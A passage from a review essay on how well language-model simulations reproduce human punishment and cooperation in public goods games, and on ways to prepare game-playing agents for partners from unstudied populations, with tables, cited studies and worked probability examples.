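where D is the distance between the simulated and human distributions of outcomes, D₀ is the distance for an uninformed guess, and D_h is the typical distance between two human samples. A simulation no better than the guess scores 0, and one as close as a second human sample scores 100.

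| Description given to the simulated players | Score |
|---|---|
| How sharply they withdraw after others behave badly | 65.5 |
| Every feature their record supported | 62.5 |
| Summaries of other people's survey answers | 18.6 |
| None | −1.0 |
| General-purpose American personas | −1.5 |
| Backstories based on an American election survey | −8.7 |

One relevant fact about how people had behaved helped more than a general biography, and it remained useful under new rules. But the new participants came from the same research project as the old ones, so the test didn't involve a new population. The method also needs records of people playing a similar game, which a designer lacks for an unstudied population. When Na and colleagues simulated the public goods games with profiles from a game about choosing numbers, the score fell to −68.0.

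They scored group efficiency, which is 0 when a group earns as much as if nobody contributed (80 tokens under the 2008 rules) and 1 when it earns as much as if everyone contributed everything (128 tokens). A group in which everyone contributes 10 tokens and nobody assigns deduction points earns 104, for an efficiency of 0.5. A group in which everyone contributes 20 and the players assign six deduction points in total also earns 104. Efficiency is the same whether deduction points go to free riders or to contributors, so a simulation could score 100 and still predict the wrong targets.

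### What a country prompt has to change

Without behavioural records, a designer has to rely on descriptions such as nationality. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey 1,000 times each, without naming a country in the prompt. They compared its average answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

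For each nation, Atari and colleagues correlated GPT's average survey answers with people's average answers. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance, GPT's answers were less similar to people's in nations culturally farther from the United States (r = −0.70). Cultural distance is calculated from answers to the same survey, so a model that answers like Americans would show this pattern almost automatically. But similarity also correlated strongly with human development (r = 0.85), which is measured independently of the survey.

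This result concerns survey answers from a model that is now several generations old. It doesn't show how that model would have played a game, or rule out that a prompt could have changed the answers. González Bonorino and colleagues changed GPT-3.5's play with cultural profiles, and found comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Changing a model's answers is easier than making them accurate. Na and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, which found that adding participants' demographic and questionnaire data to prompts did little to improve predictions of individual responses. Na and colleagues also review earlier work in which models given demographic descriptions exaggerated the differences between groups and compressed the variation within them. That would be a serious error here, because even in the small-scale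 societies discussed earlier, about two thirds of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept was within populations.

None of these studies gave a model a country and then measured whom it fined. The available tests of punishment used models without nationalities.

### Simulated players who can fine

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o play observers who watched someone keep ten dollars instead of sharing it. Each observer could pay two dollars to take six from that person. Without distinct personas, the observers punished every time. With personas and a prompt to think about the other players' minds, 64.8 per cent punished when others would learn of their choice and 48.9 per cent when it was private.

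Personas produced some, but not all, of the variety that the model lacked without them. In a later trust game, people who knew that a partner had punished sent that partner an average of 62 per cent of their money, with a standard deviation of 37 points. Simulated players sent an average of 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 13 points. An agent trained with simulated players would meet fewer very trusting and very suspicious partners than it would among people.

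The observers could only fine a person who gave nothing, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would fine a generous person. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also describes its punishment games as ways to sanction people who break norms of cooperation. A model could do well in such games even if its tendency to punish contributors were absent or far too strong.

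In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let simulated players reward and punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round every player chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishment and one that didn't. The human figures come from the 2006 experiment that the researchers based their design on.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments for each reward |
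|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The Llama players' average contribution was within half a token of the human average, but they gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished more often than they rewarded. A designer who checked only the contributions would have thought the simulation was excellent, but an agent trained with these players would have learned very little about punishment of any kind.

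*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) covers more models: 12 open-weight ones, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Its public goods game has the same payoff rules as the 2008 experiment. To pass, a model's average contribution had to be demonstrably within 10 percentage points of a published human figure. Eight of 11 models passed for the first round, in which people give about half of their tokens. None passed for the tenth, when people give about 15 per cent. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in one. A simple rule-based player that matches what others give reproduced the human decline much better.

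In four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, the option to punish lowered final-round contributions by up to 10.6 tokens, or 53 per cent of the endowment. The models that spent the most on fines had the largest falls in contributions (rank correlation −0.84). Two models never fined anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

Bin Tareaf's conclusion that the models respond to being punished in the opposite way to humans is too broad. The human comparison for punishment comes from a single experiment, and Bin Tareaf acknowledges that most of the benchmark's human data are from WEIRD university samples. Punishment made no significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 pools in 2008, so a simulation in which fines fail to help may still resemble people in some places. Four of the 11 models also gave at least 97 per cent of their tokens in the last round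 without punishment, which left almost no room for fines to raise contributions. Neither point explains why one model's contributions fell by 10.6 tokens, though, and a designer who used that model to choose rules for Boston would wrongly reject fines.

Trivial changes to the prompt also altered the results. One model gave 21 percentage points more of its endowment when its persona appeared as a table instead of a sentence. That difference, 4.2 tokens, is almost two thirds of the gap between the most and least cooperative of the 16 human pools when nobody could punish. If a designer used one layout for simulated Omanis and another for simulated Danes, the layout alone could make the two groups appear to differ by a realistic amount.

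### The 2008 game played by Qwen models

The closest test to the 2008 experiment is a single-author preprint, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), in which six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model played under the 2008 rules. The table shows average contributions in the final round and a regression estimate of how many more deduction points players received for each extra token they gave. A positive estimate means that more generous players received more punishment.

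| Model size (billions of parameters) | Tokens given without fines | Tokens given with fines | Extra points per token given, all rounds | Extra points per token given, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

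Fines lowered final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Teo compares this with human players, whose contributions rose from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. At three sizes, generous players received more punishment over the ten rounds, which Teo likens to the antisocial punishment found in some human societies.

The resemblance to human antisocial punishment is weaker than it looks. Teo's regression uses how much the target gave, not whether the target gave more than the punisher. Suppose four players give 20, 18, 0 and 0 tokens, and the first fines only the second. The regression counts this as punishment of generosity, but the fined player gave less than the punisher, so the fine isn't antisocial. Also, in Talbot Andrews's reanalysis of the 2008 experiment, even the pools with the most antisocial punishment didn't show the clearly positive relationship between giving and being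 punished found in these three models.

The causes of the punishment may also differ between people and models. Revenge explains part of the human behaviour, but the correlation between the fines a simulated player received in one round and those it gave in the next was close to zero at every size. Teo infers that the models don't retaliate but fine whoever stands out. But the published prompts for the punishment decision list only the current round's contributions. If the models had no other record of earlier fines, they couldn't have retaliated, so the correlation doesn't show whether they would have done so with that record.

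A small model might also assign many points to large contributions because both are large numbers, or treat the points as a prize. Researchers could test this by telling the model that each point adds three tokens instead of removing three. If it still assigned points in the same way, its assignments wouldn't depend on the harm the points do. Teo tried four names for the points, including "fee" and "punishment", and found no consistent effect of harsher words on contributions. But the estimates of who received fines changed substantially with the wording, and Teo treats these estimates as a secondary finding that needs replication.

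As calculated earlier, giving an extra token raises an agent's earnings within a single round only if it lowers the expected fines by more than 0.2 points. By that test, an agent should give everything if it simulates its partners with the largest model, but nothing if it uses any of the five smaller ones.

For the public goods game, Teo's human data come from St. Gallen alone, and the comparison of whole distributions uses only the games without fines. St. Gallen had some of the least antisocial punishment in 2008. A model that matched these Swiss students perfectly would probably still be a poor copy of students in Muscat. The largest model fines low contributors, which may be a sign that bigger models play more like people, but this brings it closer to the populations researchers already know best.

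These results don't show what the strongest current models would do, because several of the models that tested poorly are small and the others are at least a year old.

### Validating a simulated population

A simulated population would be a credible source of partner models if it could match how people behave, including whom they punish, in human pools that played no part in building it. The table lists what researchers could compare in each pool.

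| Behaviour to compare | Error that the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Fines on people who gave less than the punisher, the same or more | Realistic contributions but the wrong targets |
| Fines in the first round | Antisocial punishment that appears only after a quarrel, or only before one |
| Fines given after receiving fines | Too much or too little revenge |
| Changes in contributions after a fine | Wrong predictions about whether punishment helps |
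| Differences between players and between groups | A whole country that behaves like one person |

Researchers should also check a simulation's results for individual cities and payoff rules, as well as its overall results. In their number-choosing game, Na and colleagues found that profiles improved the match to the overall distribution of choices but worsened predictions for particular payoff rules. Similarly, a simulation could produce the right total number of fines across 16 cities but assign Athens's fines to Boston.

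Matching the spread of human behaviour isn't enough either. Teo raised a measure of relative dispersion from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200, by pooling models with different settings. But this doesn't show that the simulated players differ for the same reasons as people.

Whether a simulation counts as validated also depends on the standard used. Cross and colleagues require its effects to be statistically significant and in the same direction as the human ones, but with enough simulated games, even a tiny effect becomes significant. Cross and colleagues also added components to their simulated players until the results matched known experiments, which nobody can do for a population without data. Bin Tareaf's stricter standard requires researchers to set a margin in advance, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between model and humans must lie entirely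 within it. No finding reached the benchmark's highest grade, which also requires a finding to hold when the prompt layout changes and to show signs of the same mechanism as in people.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. The 2008 results have been public for 18 years, so a model told that it is a student in Muscat might repeat the published finding that students there punished contributors, without being able to predict behaviour anywhere new. Asking the model whether it recognises the experiment won't settle this, because recognition didn't predict behaviour in Bin Tareaf's tests. Changing the payoffs is more informative. In one version of the ultimatum game, responders received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so they should have refused anything lower, but only one of the twelve models did so consistently. Another began rejecting offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, so its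 limit was near the usual human one rather than at 40.

Researchers could use Na and colleagues' score to judge whether the simulation adds anything to existing data, with the average of the other human pools as the uninformed guess. Suppose 30 per cent of contributors receive fines in a new city, compared with an average of 18 per cent in the pools already studied. If the simulation predicts 25 per cent, and two human samples typically differ by 2 points, the score is 100 × (12 − 5) / (12 − 2) = 70. If the score is zero or below, the designer would do at least as well by using the average instead.

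The cleanest test would be to run new games in cities outside the 2008 experiment and keep the results private until the simulation's predictions are on record. A few dozen groups per city, up from an average of 17 or 18 per pool in the original experiment, might be enough to detect large errors.

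## How can an agent be prepared for partners unlike those in its training data?

Designers who lack a validated simulation of the missing populations can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners in four main ways. They can record games in the new place, infer people's values from their play, train the agent with a wide variety of artificial partners, or let it revise its predictions as it plays. A designer can use several at once, but the methods differ in cost and in how far anyone has tested them outside one country.

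| Approach | What the designer needs | Tests with people in more than one country |
|---|---|---|
| Local data | Hundreds of games with people from the places concerned | An agent that outscored people in three countries |
| Inferring values | Recorded play and a list of things people might value | None known; one study compared two groups in the United States |
| Varied partners or learned norms | Days of computing, or thousands of recorded games | None known |
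| Adapting during play | A list of possible kinds of partner, with a starting probability for each | Two negotiating agents, in games without fines |

### Local data

In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues tested whether a model predicts people better if it learns only from their compatriots. They used tile-trading games that students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel had played against Gal and colleagues' hand-designed agent, which lost in Lebanon. For Lebanon and the United States, they trained models on each country's games separately and on both countries' games together. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The column for both separate models is an average weighted by each country's number of cases.

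| What the model predicts | Lebanon alone | US alone | Both separate models | One pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person accepts an offer | 75.0 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 65.9 |
| How far the person keeps a promise | 97.5 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 87.3 |
| Whether the person reaches the goal | 93.9 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Whether the agent reaches the goal | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

Separate training clearly improved only the predictions about accepting offers, raising accuracy by 8 percentage points. For the other three predictions, the gain was under 2 points. In the third row, the two methods were almost equally accurate over both countries. Haim and colleagues still count this row as evidence for separate training, because the pooled model's 85.3 per cent is well below the 93.9 per cent in Lebanon. But 95 per cent of the students in Lebanon reached the goal, so their results were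 easy to predict.

Much of the gain for offers may come just from knowing the player's country. Students in Lebanon accepted 39 per cent of offers, compared with 75 per cent in the United States. A rule that always predicted refusal in Lebanon and acceptance in the United States would be right about 70 per cent of the time, more often than the pooled model. The pooled model wasn't given this information, and adding it might have closed much of the gap.

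These figures don't measure transfer error, because the researchers didn't test a model trained on people in one country on people in the other. They also split the data at random, so decisions from the same game could appear in both the training and test data. That makes all the models look somewhat better than they would with new people.

Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, built an agent that plans with such predictions. For each offer it could make, the agent calculates

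expected score = P(accept) × V(accept) + P(refuse) × V(refuse).

V is the score the agent expects after each response, given how many of the promised tiles the person is likely to send. The agent plans two rounds ahead and uses a rough estimate for the rest of the game. It starts with a general model of people in the country, then updates its estimate of the partner's reliability with a weighted average of past and recent behaviour. If the latest round has a weight of 0.7 and a partner who had kept every promise delivers half of one, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.65.

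The training data came from 398 games, including 222 against the older agent and 112 between people in the United States and Israel. The older agent had kept nearly all its promises in Lebanon, so its games there contained little information about how people react to broken ones. To fill this gap, the researchers ran the other 64 games in Lebanon with a much less reliable version of the agent. Running games to create situations that are rare in existing records is a useful way to prepare an agent for them.

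The new agent then played 157 new people. A short version of the paper by Haim (2012) gives the average scores.

| Country | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 192.6 | 75.8 |
| Israel | 152.8 | 97.9 |
| Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.9 |

Haim's text and table differ on which of the agent's two lower scores is from Lebanon and which is from Israel, but the agent finished ahead in both countries either way.

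An agent can beat its partners without earning more, however. The older agent averaged 159 points in Lebanon, more than either of those two scores. Its partners averaged 180, about twice as much as the new agent's partners. In the United States, the new agent earned about 23 points more than the old one, but its partners earned about 70 fewer than the old one's partners. The two agents played with different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new agent won in Lebanon by leaving its partners worse off rather than by doing better itself.

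The scores also don't show how much of the advantage came from local data, because the new agent planned differently too. Giving it a model trained on the wrong country's games would separate the two effects.

Local data is hard to collect. Each game took a 70- to 80-minute session, so the 398 games took roughly 500 hours of play, and the researchers had extremely limited access to participants in Lebanon. A designer worried about antisocial punishment would also need new games with a punishment stage, since tile trading has none.

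With only a few local games, a designer can combine them with data from elsewhere. Let T be the standard deviation of the true punishment rate across pools, and E the standard error of the local estimate. A standard formula gives the local estimate a weight of

w = T² / (T² + E²)

and the average of the other pools a weight of 1 − w. Suppose contributors receive fines in 18 per cent of cases in the other pools, with T equal to 10 percentage points, and a small local trial finds 34 per cent. If E is also 10 points, w is 0.5 and the forecast is 26 per cent. A larger trial that reduces E to 5 points raises w to 0.8 and the forecast to about 31 per cent.

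### Inferring values from play

A punishment rate measured in one game may be of little use in another. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this problem by inferring the rewards that would explain someone's choices, so that an agent can apply those rewards to new tasks. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried it with 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States.

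The study used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks have separate kitchens and separate scores. The cook on the left has a shorter walk to the onions and can help the other by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup. Participants played on the left for the first 60-second round, with a program on the right that called for help. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for white participants (p < 0.001).

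The learning procedure starts with a guess at the reward for each situation and trains an agent to maximise it. It then compares how often the agent and the participants ended up in each situation, adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference, and repeats. Oliveira and colleagues ran this procedure separately for each group, with inputs that included the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion. The agent trained on Latino participants' play learned a higher reward for the other cook having an onion.

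They then tested the agents in six kitchens with different distances between the onions, the stove and the bridge. In all six, the rewards learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more than those learned from white participants. For a harder test, they invented a task in which an agent with a regular income repeatedly decides whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. They translated "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" by hand. With the value of an agent's own resource set at 1, the other agent's resource had a value of 0.27 in the rewards learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in those learned from white participants. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

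This shows that an agent can carry a learned reward into a new task, but not that people's values carry over too. An agent that values the other's money more will tend to give more away. No people played the donation task, and Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing whether the two groups would differ in it.

Comparing two groups in one country is also a narrow test of whether an agent can learn culture. The groups differed in gender as well, which Oliveira and colleagues note may affect sharing. Women made up 78 per cent of the white participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants. Participants received the same payment whatever they scored, so generosity cost them no money.

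The method has a further problem with antisocial punishment. Suppose one player doesn't care whether their partner has an onion, and another would give up some reward to take it away. Neither ever shares, so their play in this game looks the same. In a game with fines, the second player might punish a contributor, while the first would not. Inverse reinforcement learning can't distinguish the two unless the recorded game lets people give up some reward to harm others.

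Collecting the data took little time and money by comparison, about ten minutes and two dollars for most participants. But designers should be clear about what the agent should do with the inferred rewards. Oliveira and colleagues want it to act like the people it observes. They warn that it could then learn prejudice and discrimination, and they suggest monitoring and filters to address this. In a city where people fine contributors, such an agent might start fining them too, whereas a partner model only has to predict the fines.

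### Varied partners and learned norms

Zhang and colleagues prepare an agent for strangers without recording any human games for its training. They first train six artificial cooks, each by playing with a copy of itself in many randomly generated kitchens. They also save copies from early, middle and late in training, so that the population includes beginners. A new agent then learns to get the highest average score with this population,

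J = Σ P(k) × S(k),

where P(k) is how often it meets partner k and S(k) is their score together. During training, it also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires anticipating the partner's move.

With 73 human testers, this agent scored higher than agents trained with five other methods. It was also tested in a simpler game, where two players had to meet at the same goal. With new partners and new goal locations, it scored about twice as much as an agent trained by self-play in varied environments. Each of the two training stages took about a day on a computing cluster. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity of the agent's partners and kitchens limits its performance.

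None of those partners punishes contributors, because each shares its score with the other cook. They differ only in skill and habits, such as whether they walk around the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. The beginners may get in the way, but only because they lack skill. A type of partner that never appears has a P(k) of zero, so training does not prepare the agent for it.

A designer could deliberately add such partners to training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) creates a varied population by giving artificial partners randomly altered rewards. In a public goods game, a designer could use the same technique to give some partners the earlier model's extra reward, s, for each token a contributor loses, and set s high enough to make fining worthwhile.

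The designer would still have to decide how common harsh groups should be in training. In the earlier example of generous giving, the agent's plan gained 1.35 tokens with lenient partners and lost 7.2 with harsh ones. If a share q of the training groups is harsh, the plan's average result is 1.35 − 8.55q, which is negative when q is above about 16 per cent. An agent that can't tell the groups apart would then learn never to give generously, even to lenient partners. Local data is the obvious way to set q.

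For the crossing game, Yang and colleagues instead compared high-scoring games with low-scoring ones and found three features of good coordination: the outcome became predictable early, one player yielded while the other claimed priority, and the player with the better starting position usually went first. They wrote these norms into a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast network to imitate the model's decisions.

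In games with 24 new people, the network and its partners together scored 43 per cent more than pairs of people had in the original experiment. In simulated games, it also did better than networks trained directly on human play. The network trained only on the most successful human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it never learned to recover when coordination failed. An agent trained only on groups that cooperate smoothly may have the same problem.

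The participants in the original experiment also played with a scripted player that was yielding, neutral or aggressive, but none of the scripts included paying to punish a cooperative partner. Adding such a script wouldn't be enough, because the method learns norms by comparing games with high combined scores to games with low ones. Fines reduce the combined score, so games in which people punish contributors would count as failures. The agent would learn not to punish contributors itself, but it also needs to predict when others will.

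### Adapting during play

An agent can start with models of several kinds of partner and infer which kind it has met. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that infers its partner's strategy during a team game. With 119 online participants, it scored significantly higher than two other agents, including one trained as a best response to a whole population. Its partners shared its goal, so the experiment is evidence that an agent can adapt to different styles of teamwork, but not that it can adapt to antisocial punishment.

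Albrecht and Stone describe the general method, type-based reasoning. The designer lists the possible types of partner and gives each a prior, the probability the agent assigns to it before play begins. After each observation, the agent raises the probability of the types that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. If the true type or a similar one is on the list, a few observations are often enough to identify it.

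As an invented example, suppose lenient groups fine a contributor in 5 per cent of rounds and harsh groups in 40 per cent. The agent contributes in five rounds and receives fines in three. The probability of that sequence is 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.02304 in a harsh group and 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.000113 in a lenient one, so the fines are about 204 times as likely in a harsh group. If the prior for a harsh group is π, the new probability is

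204π / (204π + 1 − π).

| Prior for a harsh group | After fines in three of five rounds | Typical rounds in a harsh group before the agent thinks it is probably harsh |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 17% | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

An agent that gives a prior of 0.1 per cent to a group that keeps fining in 40 per cent of rounds would typically still be wrong about that group at the end of a ten-round game. If the prior is zero, no number of fines can change its belief. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) discusses how predictions become arbitrarily accurate over time if the agent's beliefs give some probability to everything that can really happen. An agent that considers only lenient groups does not meet this condition, because it treats a group that fines this often as impossible.

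A designer can guard against an incomplete list of partner types by having the agent check whether any type on the list explains the behavior it sees. For example, a lenient group would fine a contributor in three or more of five rounds only about once in 860 games. If the observed behavior would be that rare even for the best-fitting type, the agent could stop relying on its list and play cautiously.

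The calculation treats each round as independent, but fines may come in clusters if one fine starts a feud. Three fines in a row are then weaker evidence of a harsh group than three separate ones. The agent should also consider whether it provoked the fines by fining somebody earlier.

An agent can learn from anonymous fines that someone in its group punishes contributors, but not who. Suppose it knows that exactly one of its three partners does this, and all three have otherwise behaved alike. Each has a one-third chance of being the punisher, and another anonymous fine doesn't change that. If the agent retaliates against one of them, it will pick the wrong partner two times in three. Cutting its contribution from 20 tokens to 5 avoids singling anyone out, but leaves each partner 6 tokens worse off, including the two who didn't fine it.

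The fines might also have nothing to do with the agent's generosity. If it gives 20 tokens in every round, a group that fines only contributors looks the same as one that fines everybody. Giving less would reduce the fines in the first group but not in the second. To tell them apart, the agent has to vary its contribution and see whether the fines change.

### The danger of starting out suspicious

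Raising the prior for harsh groups makes the agent learn faster when its partners are harsh, but can destroy cooperation when they are lenient. Using the gains and losses from the generous-giving example, the plan gains an average of 0.92 tokens if the prior is 5 per cent. If the prior is 20 per cent, the plan loses an average of 0.36 tokens, so the agent gives only 5 tokens from the start.

In that example, nobody fines the agent for giving 5, so it sees nothing that could correct its suspicion, and its partners never get to respond to a generous gift. Albrecht and Stone note that players with different priors can settle into a subjective equilibrium, in which each does what seems best given their beliefs, although at least one would do better if they knew how the others would really respond. With lenient partners, the agent loses only 1.35 tokens by being cautious, but the group as a whole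 loses about 25, because the agent gives 15 fewer tokens in the first round and the others give 27 fewer over the rest of the game.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a strategy between unconditional cooperation and constant suspicion, in which an agent stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. An agent could apply this to fines by first testing a moderate gift. Giving 10 tokens instead of 5 costs it 3 tokens before fines, and the group's reaction is some evidence of how the group would treat a larger gift. The test makes more sense in a ten-round game than in a single meeting, where the agent has no later rounds to use what it learns.

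### Country labels and stereotypes

Setting the prior by a partner's country raises a different objection, because the agent then treats people according to what their compatriots did. Suppose it starts with a 5 per cent prior for groups in one country and 40 per cent in another. A lenient group in the second country would have to go six rounds without fining the agent's contributions to earn the trust that groups in the first country had at the start. The group may never get that chance, because a 40 per cent prior is high enough to stop the agent from giving generously at all.

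Group averages can be poor guides to individuals even when the difference between groups is real. In the onion-sharing game of Oliveira and colleagues, the difference between the two groups accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing, according to a calculation from the published test statistic. An agent that expected a Latino partner to share and a white partner not to would often be wrong. Haim and colleagues also stress that behaviour varies widely within a culture, which is why their agent adapts to the person it is playing with.

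Inferring a partner's culture from their behaviour doesn't solve the problem. *Identifying Culture and Leveraging Cultural Differences for Negotiation Agents* (2012) investigates how to identify negotiators' cultures from negotiation transcripts. This could help when an agent knows little else about its partners. But if the agent has seen how someone bargains, it can use that behaviour to predict their next move without first assigning them to a culture.

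Ignoring place altogether is also harmful, because an agent with the same low prior everywhere will lose tokens in harsh groups before it adapts, and the person it works for bears the loss. Designers can reduce the harm from labels by using local data to decide which types belong on the list, while giving everyone the same generous first move. They can also look for causes other than nationality, such as whether the players know one another or whether the rules allow anonymous fines. If anonymity encourages antisocial punishment in a setting, changing that rule would protect the agent without making it distrust anyone.
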